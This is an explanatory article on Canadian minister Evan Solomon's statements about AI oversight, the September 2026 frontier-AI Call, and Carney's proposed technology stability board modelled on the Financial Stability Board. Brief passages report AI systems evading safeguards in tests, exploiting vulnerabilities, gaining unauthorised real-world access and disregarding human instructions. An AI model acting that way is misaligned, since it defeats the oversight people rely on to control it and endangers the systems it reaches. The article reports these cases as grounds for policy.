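# Evan Solomon on Canada's role in global AI oversight after the September 2026 frontier AI statement

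## What did Canada sign in September 2026?

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* is a joint statement by twenty-two political leaders, including Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who want stronger oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They published it on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in New York. On 23 September, reporters in Ottawa asked Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, whether the country was leading such efforts, and he pointed to measures at home. According to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), he was suggesting that the government does not take a leading role internationally. Whether that is a fair account of Canada's position depends partly on what Carney signed and how he came to sign it.

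Carney alone signed for Canada. Solomon is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, and he is also responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, according to *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026). The minister who answers questions about AI safety in Ottawa therefore also has an economic portfolio.

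### Why AI safety rose up the agenda

A few years before the September 2026 statement, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and AI pioneer, had warned that the technology could threaten humanity. But according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), such warnings had largely dropped out of the headlines after the Trump administration took office and several governments, including Canada's, turned to AI's economic benefits.

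Warnings about AI returned in the second week of September, this time from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, accused them in a post on X of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Norwegian news agency NTB covered that post in *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) and reported that over 1,000 American AI workers had signed an appeal to slow development. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the chief executives joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the pace should come down and that companies would have to coordinate to achieve it. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon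 Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right."

The executives' warnings were decisive for at least one head of government, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre. He told NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in. By then, he was in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, was sceptical of the warnings. He told a Montreal conference on 16 September that a figure like 10 per cent is a gut feeling presented as a measurement, not a mathematical result. He also suspected a few Silicon Valley firms of trying to write rules that would keep competitors out, and Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, said that calls for a slowdown serve the interests of American AI companies. Gomez's point about the number is a good one, because Hubinger's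 estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. That doesn't make the worry baseless, and the suspicion about motives fits Amodei better than Coxon, who no longer worked for either firm and was attacking both.

The other, less speculative source of alarm was documented cases of AI systems disregarding human instructions. The Canadian Press attributed the mood of those weeks partly to these cases, and the leaders who signed the Call also relied on similar evidence. By the time they met in New York, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was ranking uncontrolled AI with the climate and inequality crises as one of three existential risks, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language press release that accompanied the launch.

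### What the signers ask for

The official text is about 250 words long in English. The Norwegian government published a copy, and the President of the Republic of Finland published one online as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders begin with the benefits of AI for lives, science and economies, then state that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". As evidence, they say that AI systems have recently got around the safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without authorisation. They also say that leading scientists and executives warn that development could outrun the ability to manage it. The leaders name no incident, company or date, so readers cannot tell from the document which cases they had in mind.

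The statement does not mention extinction or give any probability. This probably made it easier to sign, since a leader who shared Gomez's view of the 10 per cent figure could still accept every sentence about risk. It also does not call for a pause or a slowdown, although Amodei had asked for one a week earlier. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), the fullest account of the launch, reports that Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, described the options as competing, cooperating or slowing development, and chose cooperation. Støre came closer to Amodei's position, saying that work on the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control.

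The statement then sets out two principles. AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, and people must develop and use it in line with international law. The leaders add the condition that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This presumably mattered to Kenya and South Africa, which are among the signatories. It also partly answers the complaint that safety rules protect those already ahead.

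After this preamble, the leaders "welcome" other recent initiatives, without naming them, and "call for" action from companies, governments and UN members.

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks. It is unclear what "mandatory" means, since a company could require the tests under its own rules or a parliament could require them by law. The leaders direct the demand at companies, and none of them promises a law. Støre went further in Digi.no, saying companies would also need the means to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm, but the official text doesn't mention stopping development.

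The leaders write that governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate common standards" and be more open with one another, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. These requests are mostly addressed to the signers themselves, so they are the closest the statement comes to a commitment. Refusing to share an incident report would be awkward for Canada after signing. But the leaders did not define a serious incident, say who should receive the reports or set a date for having a system in place, and they pledged no money for the countries that lack expertise.

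The demand that drew the most attention concerns a new institution and is also the most cautious. The leaders say UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" a body able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra checks or consultation between states. The leaders give no example of a threshold and do not say who would measure it. Crossing one would lead to a meeting but would not require anyone to switch anything off.

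Several accounts of the statement are firmer than the official text. In Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026), which relays Al Jazeera, the body would "set and enforce standards", but the official text doesn't mention enforcement. In a fact box in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), the institution would summon states that cross the limits, but the thresholds in the official text concern what AI can do. Stubb added to the confusion by dropping the word "explore" and urging UN members, in the President of the Republic of Finland's release, to act so that such bodies come to exist.

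Carney and the other signatories agreed only to explore the idea of an institution, but they asked outright for company testing and shared incident reports. The document is not legally binding. It has no ratification procedure, deadline or penalty, and it sets up no secretariat. Other leaders can join by endorsing it. A signatory who ignored it would damage only their reputation.

When the public broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call changes, Micaelsen partly conceded that it changes little. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported the minister's defence that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they have when a few companies in a few countries lead the research. Støre drew a parallel with nuclear technology, which led states to a non-proliferation treaty and an agency with inspection routines, the IAEA. The Call falls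 far short of either. Asked who would take it forward, Støre declined to say whether the work belonged in the UN or in regional bodies, and mentioned that the G7, under French leadership, was working on ideas.

### Who started it and who signed

The Call began as an idea for a joint appeal, raised over dinner at a meeting about the Arctic. Petteri Orpo, the Prime Minister of Finland, hosted the meeting for European leaders in Rovaniemi on 13 and 14 September. Nilsen (2026), in *Støre heads to Rovaniemi for Arctic security talks*, reported beforehand that Støre had an invitation although Norway is outside the EU. Støre and Stubb agreed to front the appeal, and a week of hectic telephoning followed to gather as many names as possible for the UN week. Støre also spoke to Guterres, who welcomed the plan.

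The signatories at the launch were the leaders or foreign ministers of Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. The list from the Norwegian prime minister's office matches the Finnish one, but news reports differ on the number of countries and the date. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) is based on the Dutch government's release of the text on 22 September, which added another version.

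| Account | Signatories | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| President of the Republic of Finland | 22 leaders from 20 countries | 21 September |
| Pajhwok Afghan News | 20 countries and the EU | 21 September |
| Stanciuc | 21 countries and the European Commission | 22 September |
| The Canadian Press | 20 countries | 22 September |

The Finnish count of 20 countries is right for the launch. Of the 22 names, von der Leyen represents no country, and Stubb and Orpo both represent Finland. Counting every name as a country gives 22. The figure of 21 most likely comes from leaving out von der Leyen but counting Finland twice, though one late addition to the Dutch copy would give the same total. "The EU" is also imprecise, because von der Leyen signed as head of the Commission, the Union's executive, and only eight of the 27 member states signed for themselves.

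The Finnish president's office put the text online on Monday 21 September, before noon in New York, so time zones cannot explain the later date of 22 September. The Dutch release came out on Tuesday 22 September. President Trump also told the General Assembly that day that the United States rejects global control of AI, and reporters who covered the two stories together may have given them the same date.

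Stanciuc noted on 22 September that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Within the G7, only Canada and Germany signed as countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all American, so the demand for testing before release was aimed mainly at companies whose own government had not backed it. Støre acknowledged that progress depends heavily on what Washington and Beijing do. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency, so not signing did not necessarily mean opposing the statement's aim.

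### How early Carney came in

Carney was among the first to sign. His name is on the list that the Finnish and Norwegian governments published at the launch, and Digi.no counted Canada among the countries whose leaders had already signed. The idea dates from the Rovaniemi meeting, so Carney must have agreed to it within about eight days. That is fast for a text that touches on a new international institution, but the leaders of 19 other countries were just as fast. His name is near the top of the list because the names after the Norwegian and Finnish initiators are in alphabetical order by country, with one slip.

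The exact day Canada signed is harder to establish. On Sunday 20 September, Støre was travelling to Canada to discuss the appeal with Carney, which places their meeting on the eve of the launch. The public record of that meeting is mostly about other subjects. *Joint statement by Prime Minister Carney and Prime Minister of Norway* (Carney and Støre, 2026) emphasises Arctic security, defence and Ukraine. *Carney touts 'right partnerships' in Arctic as he welcomes Norwegian PM* (The Canadian Press, 2026) covers submarines and Russian threats at length and does not mention AI. Støre may have come to win Carney's signature, or Carney may have given it by telephone days before and wanted to discuss the next step. Either is consistent with what the two governments made public.

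There is no sign that Canada helped write the Call. Xinhua's *EU leaders call for stronger Arctic role at summit in Finland* (2026) does not name Carney as a participant in Rovaniemi, and mentions Canada only because the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted it among the outside partners in Arctic discussions. In their statements at the launch, Støre and Stubb presented the initiative as their own and credited no Canadian with any of the wording. The only hint of Canadian involvement is that Carney had told Bloomberg earlier in the week of 14 September that the world needed a "technology stability board", which somewhat resembles the institution in the Call. But many people were proposing international AI bodies that month, so the resemblance is weak evidence of authorship. Canadian officials may have suggested changes during the week of telephone calls, but neither Støre nor Stubb mentioned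 any.

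## What did Solomon say about Canada's role?

The Canadian Press inferred from how Evan Solomon answered a question in Ottawa on 23 September that Canada isn't leading on AI oversight, but it does not quote him saying so. In the same exchange, he said Canada had a "very leading" role, but he was talking about funding for Yoshua Bengio's research, not work between governments.

A government can lead an initiative by starting it, convening other governments to work on it, or contributing money or expertise. Solomon was much more willing to claim some of these roles for Canada than others.

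### Montreal, 16 September

A week before the Ottawa exchange, Solomon appeared on a panel with Aidan Gomez at All In, an AI conference in Montreal. Carney had just proposed his technology stability board in the Bloomberg interview, modeling it on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies without binding legal power. Solomon was therefore asked whether Canada would lead the push for a global AI body.

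He replied that Carney had talked to other leaders about it. According to The Canadian Press, he added that these conversations were not "coming out of thin air" or something "one country is trying to take credit for".

Solomon's remark about thin air implies that Canada had a part in the idea's history, because Carney had been talking to the other leaders. He declined to claim ownership of the idea in his remark about credit. But the question was about what Canada would do next, and Solomon answered about who deserved credit for what had already happened. A country can lead a negotiation and still share the credit, so his answer is consistent with Canada either leading or leaving the job to someone else.

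Ursula von der Leyen claimed a larger role for Europe that day than Solomon did for Canada. In a speech in France that Carney attended, she said Europe was "in the position to shape global efforts" on AI and that she would invite the main AI companies to talks. She named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners in evaluating models and giving early warning. Solomon could probably have made a similar claim for Canada without offending anyone, so his wording looks deliberate.

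He was just as indirect about whether AI poses an existential risk, saying "We take all the risks seriously" and that Canada had "already taken a lot of action". As an example, he cited new funding for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that studies and tests the risks of advanced AI. Separately, he announced a Canadian and German investment that day in LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop AI designed to be safe from the start. A week later in Ottawa, he again answered a broad question by pointing to things the government had funded or proposed.

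### The G7 talks, 22 September

Solomon's next reported remarks came on 22 September, the day after the Call launched. In The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), he said he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about establishing a technology stability board, which would evaluate AI models before their release. The previous Friday, he had also spoken with other G20 countries about AI safety. The article contains no question, so it is unclear whether a reporter had asked him about leadership or he had raised the talks himself.

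The headline's phrase "Working with G7" to set up an organisation implies that the other six governments had agreed to create one, but the agency reported only that Solomon had talked to them about it. They may have supported the idea or simply listened. The agency also paraphrased everything he said except the name of the board, and did not report who had called the talks. His remarks show that Canada was promoting the idea among its allies, but not whether it was leading the effort.

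### Ottawa, 23 September

On the Wednesday, Solomon spoke to reporters before a caucus meeting of his party's parliamentarians. Bengio's work was already in the news because he was due to address the UN Security Council later that day.

The Canadian Press published its first account, Anja Karadeglija's *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026), at 12:22 p.m. Ottawa time. It reported that Solomon had met his international counterparts after Carney spoke to other leaders about the board. Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety. On whether Canada was taking a leadership role in those efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for AI chatbots. He also said Canada was taking a "very leading" role by investing C$150 million in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI.

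Karadeglija paraphrased the question, and it is not obvious which efforts the reporters meant. Her first account describes the ministers' meetings and the plan for a board but does not mention the Call, so the question was most likely about the meetings and the board. Her later, longer version mentions the Call first, and a reader could easily think the reporters had asked whether Canada was leading on that. The difference matters because Norway and Finland had started the Call, while Carney himself was promoting the board. Declining to claim leadership of the Call would only have been accurate, but declining to claim leadership of the board would be more surprising.

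The Canadian Press published the longer version at 2:39 p.m., adding the Call, President Trump's rejection of global controls and a fuller quotation from Solomon. In that quotation, he said that Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" to "set up...regulation on AI safety and reliability". The agency also added its interpretation that he had "suggested the government isn't taking a leading role internationally".

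Nothing in the fuller quotation supports that addition. "Absolutely" makes Solomon sound more committed, and regulation is a more ambitious aim than talks. The three dots are a small problem because they fall where he named what Canada and its partners would set up. They could mark a pause or missing words, perhaps the name of the board. The French version, L'Écho de Laval's *Le Canada travaille avec des partenaires sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), puts the dots in square brackets, which normally mark an omission. No recording or transcript of the exchange appears to be public, so any missing words may be impossible to recover.

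The agency's reading is still reasonable. Asked directly about leadership, Solomon talked about Canadian legislation instead of saying yes, and politicians rarely pass up a chance to say that their country leads. Karadeglija may also have heard a tone or hesitation that does not come through in print. But the published words show only that Solomon declined to claim a leading role, which is weaker than suggesting that Canada doesn't have one. The word "alongside" adds little, because a country can lead others while working alongside them, and in both English versions he uses the word to describe Canada's work with its partners, before the agency reports the leadership question.

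Two news outlets gave readers opposite impressions of Solomon's position. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026) used his "very leading" remark as its summary, so people who read only the top of the page would have learned that he was claiming leadership. L'Écho de Laval opened by reporting that Solomon had hinted that the government was not playing "un rôle de premier plan" (a leading role) on the world stage.

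The French translation also obscures a link between the question and the answer. In English, Solomon's "very leading" echoes the questioner's "leadership", and he seems to have picked up the word and applied it to something he was happy to claim. The French version uses "premier plan" in the question and "très prépondérant" in the answer. "Prépondérant" is closer to "predominant", so French readers saw a larger claim with less connection to the question.

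### Which kind of leading did he claim?

In September, Solomon affirmed that Canada leads by contributing money and expertise. He had given much the same answer seven months earlier, when Karadeglija interviewed him on a trip that included the Munich Security Conference. She reported in CTV News' *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together* that he pointed to Bengio when asked whether Canada would take a leadership role in AI governance. He added that the Germans were interested too, because they saw Canada as "taking a leadership role in those governance questions". So in February he accepted that description of Canada's role in governance, but attributed the judgement to Germany. His September claim was narrower, since it covered an investment, but he made it in his own voice.

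This is also why his Ottawa remarks do not contradict the agency's conclusion. Funding a Montreal non-profit can put Canada ahead in safety research without giving it any particular standing among governments. The agency probably used "internationally" to mean in diplomacy, in which case Canada could be "very leading" in research and an ordinary participant in the negotiations.

Solomon said less about convening governments, although he seems to have done so. He told reporters on 22 September only that he had spoken with other G20 countries on Friday 18 September. Three weeks later, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) reported that Solomon had "convened a meeting of like-minded ministers" on 18 September to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. The date suggests that this was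 the same event, even though the G20 includes governments that Ottawa is unlikely to call like-minded.

If the government's account is right, Solomon had brought ministers together five days before the Ottawa exchange and could have cited the meeting as proof of leadership. He did not do so in either English version. A government department has an interest in making its minister look important, but the ministers who took part would know who had invited them, so the claim is probably true. One meeting is a thin record, but it gives Canada a stronger case as a convener than Solomon made in September.

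In his Montreal and Ottawa answers, Solomon left open whether Canada had proposed the board or joined a discussion already under way. In Montreal he said Carney had raised the idea of a global body with other leaders, but added that he was not trying to take credit. In Ottawa he again mentioned Carney's conversations but did not say whose idea the board was.

### Did he return to the question after September?

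Solomon does not appear to have answered the leadership question again in October. His visit to London on 13 October was an obvious occasion, since Canada and Britain were renewing a partnership on AI security, but that day's official statement does not quote him. Two days later, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2026), whose headline continues "to advance Canada's global AI leadership". Solomon had avoided the word "leadership" in September, but "AI leadership" could refer to companies and research as easily as to oversight. A press office's headline is also poor evidence of what a minister would say to a reporter.

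By November, official statements were again emphasizing partnership. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) covers his trip to Berlin, where he spoke at a session on cooperation among middle powers, states that have influence but are less powerful than the United States or China. He said that "trusted partnerships are essential" to a secure AI future and that Canada was advancing such partnerships with Germany and European allies. This is close to the "alongside" used in September.

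Solomon was more forthcoming at a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November, where the reporter Jarryd Jäger asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that Solomon said he and Carney had proposed a technology stability board. This went further than his description in Montreal of conversations that no single country owned, because he was claiming to have started something. However, the wording is Jäger's paraphrase, and Solomon did not call the proposal leadership.

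In Vancouver, Solomon told Jäger that "there's a domestic response and there's an international response", and he began with the domestic one, listing legislation, a planned digital regulator and money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Jäger had not asked about leadership, so Solomon was not dodging that question. He seems to start with domestic measures whenever AI safety comes up, so his turn to domestic legislation in Ottawa on 23 September is weaker evidence that he was conceding anything about Canada's place abroad.

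## What is Carney's technology stability board, and how far has it got?

Carney's technology stability board would do for AI roughly what the Financial Stability Board (FSB) does for finance. He and Solomon do not appear to have published a plan for it, and no other government appears to have committed to creating the board.

### What Carney and Solomon have described

Carney described the board briefly in his Bloomberg interview, saying that "ultimately" a board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense", as The Canadian Press quoted him. "Ultimately" suggests that the board would come at the end of a longer process. He also said "in our view", which suggests he was giving the government's position.

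Solomon said that the board would evaluate models before release, but it is unclear what he meant. The Canadian Press wrote that it "would evaluate AI models for testing", which could mean that the board would run the tests itself or only decide which models others should test. Running tests would require technical staff, a lot of computing power and access to unreleased models, while choosing models would require little more than a committee and some agreed criteria.

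Carney's own interest in the subject seems to have started from a different worry, that many countries depend on the same few AI products, so one failure, or one decision in Washington, affects them all at once. In June, a US export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stan (2026), in *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, reported that Carney, on a visit to Ireland, said this "can happen with over-reliance on certain models" and compared it to the links between banks that made the 2008 crisis so damaging. Testing before release would not have helped, because a government order caused the shutdown.

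Carney's comparison with banking began with dependence on a few suppliers, while Solomon describes the board in terms of dangerous models. One body could deal with both, but it would need different expertise for each.

Neither man seems to have said which countries would belong to the board, whether the United States and China would be among them, who would pay for it or where it would sit. The biggest unanswered question is what powers it would have. Governments could start exchanging test results under an informal agreement within months, but a board with the right to block a release would need legislation in the countries where developers are based, above all the United States. It is also unclear whether Carney sees the board as the institution that he and the other signers of the Call agreed to explore, or as a separate one.

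### How the Financial Stability Board works

Since Carney offered the FSB as his model, its rules are the best available guide to what he wants. He knows them well, having chaired the FSB from November 2011 until the start of December 2018, first as Governor of the Bank of Canada and then as Governor of the Bank of England. investingLive's *BOE's Carney says global economy has demonstrated resilience* (2016) reports that he spoke in Beijing as the FSB's head about reforms in asset management.

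The leaders of the G20 created the FSB in April 2009, after the banking crisis. They built it from the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller body that the G7 countries had set up ten years earlier, by adding members and strengthening its mandate.

The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are mostly finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. These come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, according to the FSB's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), and the other members are international financial institutions and groups of regulators. The United States and China both belong. About 70 other jurisdictions take part through six regional groups. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB, and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, hosts its secretariat in Basel.

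Under the FSB's charter, the work goes through roughly four stages:

1. Members look for weaknesses that could spread from one country's financial system to others.
2. They agree on a standard by consensus. A specialist body, such as the Basel Committee for banks, often writes the technical rules.
3. Each government puts the standard into its own law or regulation.
4. Members review one another's progress, and the FSB publishes the results.

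FSB members promise to implement the standards and undergo the reviews, but the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB cannot fine a government or overrule a national supervisor. A country that falls behind faces embarrassment in front of the G20, and its banks may have to pay more to borrow if investors take a bad review seriously.

In 2013, when Carney chaired the FSB, the G20 leaders asked it to make sure that investors rather than taxpayers bear the losses when a very large bank fails. The FSB published a proposal in 2014 and a final standard in November 2015. The standard called for the largest banks to hold shares and long-term debt worth at least 16 per cent of their risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18 per cent from 2022. The Federal Reserve adopted this as a US rule in December 2016, and the EU legislated in 2019. The banks complied because their own authorities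 required it. About six years passed between the G20's request and the first deadline.

Governments do not always keep to what they agree. They had agreed to apply the last part of Basel III, a set of rules on bank capital, from January 2023. Canada applied most of it that year, but the United States, the EU and the UK all missed the date. The FSB could only record the delay and urge them to proceed.

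### Does the model suit AI?

The FSB has already done a little work on frontier AI, because the newest models can find weaknesses in the software that banks use. In April 2026, it planned to share what its members had learned about Anthropic's Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Tiff Macklem, the Governor of the Bank of Canada, thought it was "a bit early" to be prescriptive about solutions. By the end of August, Bailey was warning that new models posed a growing threat to financial stability. Vasques's *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to strengthen cybersecurity and do more to correct vulnerabilities.

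This is useful work, and four months from exchanging information to a public warning is fast for an international body. But Bailey was asking financial authorities to protect themselves from models that companies had already built. The FSB has no say over what an AI developer releases. A technology stability board would cover more than finance, but if Carney gave it the same powers as the FSB, it would also have little or no say over releases.

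Some of the FSB's methods would carry over easily to AI. A fault in a widely used model, like a failing bank, can cause trouble in many countries at once. Each national authority sees only part of the problem, so they would all learn more by sharing information confidentially. The FSB also publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would damage the world economy, and those banks face stricter rules. A technology board could list the most capable models, using a capability threshold instead of a bank's size and links to other banks. Because the FSB is not based on a treaty, a similar body for AI could start without parliamentary ratification.

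The location of the AI companies is a much harder problem. The FSB's November 2025 list had 29 banks from ten countries, including two from Canada. So a government that wanted stricter rules for foreign banks usually had large banks of its own to put under the same rules, and it could refuse a foreign bank a licence. The leading AI developers are in the United States, and their strongest competitors are in China. Canada would be asking those two countries to accept checks that would barely affect Canadian companies, and it has little to offer in return except expertise and a modest market.

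The board could also agree on a standard that most of its members have no regulator to enforce. When the FSB agrees on a rule, every member has a national supervisor that can inspect and punish banks. Few governments have anything similar for advanced AI, and Canada's digital regulator is still only planned.

AI capabilities are also harder to measure than bank capital. A bank's capital ratio comes from audited accounts, yet supervisors have argued for decades about how to calculate it. A model's score on a dangerous task depends on how long the testers try and which tools they give it, so two competent teams could disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. Developers release new models every few months, so a six-year process is close to useless.

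Better tests and new regulators could reduce these problems over time. Canada can't do much about where the companies are based, so their location seems the most serious objection to Carney's analogy. The best reply is that the United States joined the FSB even though American banks were among the main targets of the new rules. It had a reason to join, since common standards also bound its banks' foreign competitors. Washington could reason the same way about Chinese AI developers if it believed that Beijing would follow the rules and that outsiders could check whether it did.

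Solomon's account of the board raises a separate difficulty, because the FSB does not examine individual banks or approve their products before sale. National supervisors do that kind of work. A board that judged each new model would be more like a medicines regulator, and more intrusive than anything Carney chaired. Perhaps Solomon meant that national testing bodies would evaluate the models and the board would coordinate their work. That would fit Carney's comparison better and be easier for other governments to accept.

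### An example: a US model crosses a threshold

Suppose an American company has finished a model that, in the company's own tests, can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Governments have already agreed to treat this ability as a capability threshold. The company plans to release the model in three weeks.

An FSB-style board would have no right to demand the test results, so the company would have to volunteer them or the US government would have to obtain them and pass them on. If the United States were a member, its officials could share the results in confidence, and testers in Britain or Canada could try to reproduce them if they had access to the model. The members would then compare findings and might advise the company to wait two months while software makers fixed the weaknesses that the model can exploit. Under a consensus rule like the FSB's, an American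 objection would block even this advice.

Even if the members agreed, the US government would still decide whether to delay the release. Other governments could act only at home, for example by telling banks and power companies to update their software or by restricting the model's use. A peer review could later record that the US government had ignored the advice, but by then the model would have been on the market for months.

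If the United States were not a member, the board might first hear of the model when the company announced it. Its members could still test the released version and warn one another. This would have some value, but it would not be the pre-release evaluation that Solomon described.

The institution in the Call would convene states once the model had crossed the threshold, possibly including many that have no testers of their own and would otherwise get no warning. It could also help verify the company's results. But the signers have not said who would determine that the model had crossed the threshold. If determining this took a month, the ministers would be meeting about a model that was already public. A large meeting would also be a bad place to discuss exactly how the model breaks into networks, so most governments would probably receive only a summary.

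The US government controls the important steps in both cases. It can make an American company report its results, and it can delay a release. It could also use export controls to stop the company from giving foreign testers access, even if the company wanted to cooperate. The June ban showed how quickly the government can act. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the two Anthropic models became available again on 1 July. It also describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

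In the example, American officials might well have had the model for a week or more before anyone abroad heard of it. A board could give them a second opinion and warn everyone else, but only if those officials chose to share what they knew.

### Canada's campaign from September to December

Solomon came to support this kind of project late. When he first became minister, he said that Canada would not "over-index" on regulation and pointed out that the United States and China weren't interested in it, CKOM reported. After an earlier meeting of G7 ministers, he praised the group as a way to find alignment but added that "every country is going to chart its own path". The Trump administration has not become keener on international rules since then, so it is Canada that has changed its position.

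His first known step after Carney's interview was to convene the ministers' meeting of 18 September. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada did not name the ministers who attended or report any agreements. The board may well have been on the agenda, since Carney had raised it only days before, but the department did not say so.

On 22 September, Solomon took the idea to his G7 counterparts. The G7 is a sensible place to begin because the FSB grew out of a G7 forum. But the group includes the United States, and Trump's speech to the UN the same day made US support for a new international board look unlikely, whatever an American official may have told Solomon in private.

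The board was missing from the next official statement where one might expect it, issued when Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October. The statement listed recent steps the two countries had taken to advance global AI security. For Canada, these were Carney's signature on the Call and Solomon's meeting of 18 September. Because the statement was joint, the British may not have wanted to seem to endorse the board. The officials who drafted it may also have included only things that had already happened.

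Carney took up the subject himself in China, where he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 17 November. Shenzhen was the last stop on a tour of four summits, according to The Canadian Press' *6 takeaways from Carney’s tour of Asia, Ireland* (2026). Canada and France had joined the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security eight days before the meeting.

The Canadian account of the meeting with Xi is friendly and vague on AI. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) summarises that account, in which the two leaders recognised AI's potential and risks, supported safe development through cooperation and dialogue, and agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. They gave no timetable and did not name a body to coordinate the work. AI was not the main business of the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney advances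 Canada’s strategic partnership with China* (2026) lists trade, commerce and culture in its full headline, and Xinhua's *Xi says improvement, development of China-Canada relations right choice* (2026) opens with Xi's approval of better relations in general.

Carney was more forceful the next day at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States and China. He called the lack of global AI governance "an enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop frameworks for it. He named risks to the economy, democracy and human dignity, and biological threats, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). As starting points, he proposed that countries develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. EconoTimes does not report him mentioning the board or saying who would organise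 the work.

These starting points are much more modest than testing models before release. That was probably wise for this audience, since a government can describe what went wrong in an incident without letting foreigners examine its companies' unreleased products. Carney also met Trump on the sidelines of the summit that day (Richardson, 2026, *CTV News in China*).

Solomon spoke about the board again on 3 December, at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa. He told reporters that Canada wanted something set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). The setting partly explains the emphasis on cybersecurity, and recent events may too. Global News ran its story, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026), with a clip of Carney confirming that a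 cyberattack on a government website had compromised "some data".

In under three months, the government had gone from saying a board would "ultimately" make sense to saying the world needed one soon. Solomon's appeal suggests the talks had produced little by then, since he would probably have announced a founding group of countries if he had one.

### Has any other government committed itself?

The US administration had rejected the general idea long before Carney raised it. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to EconoTimes. Trump went further in September, dismissing the fear of AI taking over as a "Hoax" in an online post, The Canadian Press reported. Neither man was responding directly to Canada's proposal. They might not consider a board that only exchanged information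 to be "global governance", but neither has indicated that he would welcome one.

Xi agreed with Carney to cooperate on global AI governance, but that agreement does not commit him to Carney's board. China also has its own proposal, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025. Beijing could honour its agreement with Carney and still put all its effort into that organization.

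The European Commission has come closer to Carney's plan in substance, since the partnership that Ursula von der Leyen offered in September would perform many of the functions of a technology stability board. But she was describing cooperation among partners and did not adopt his plan. The other signers of the Call can still choose a very different institution.

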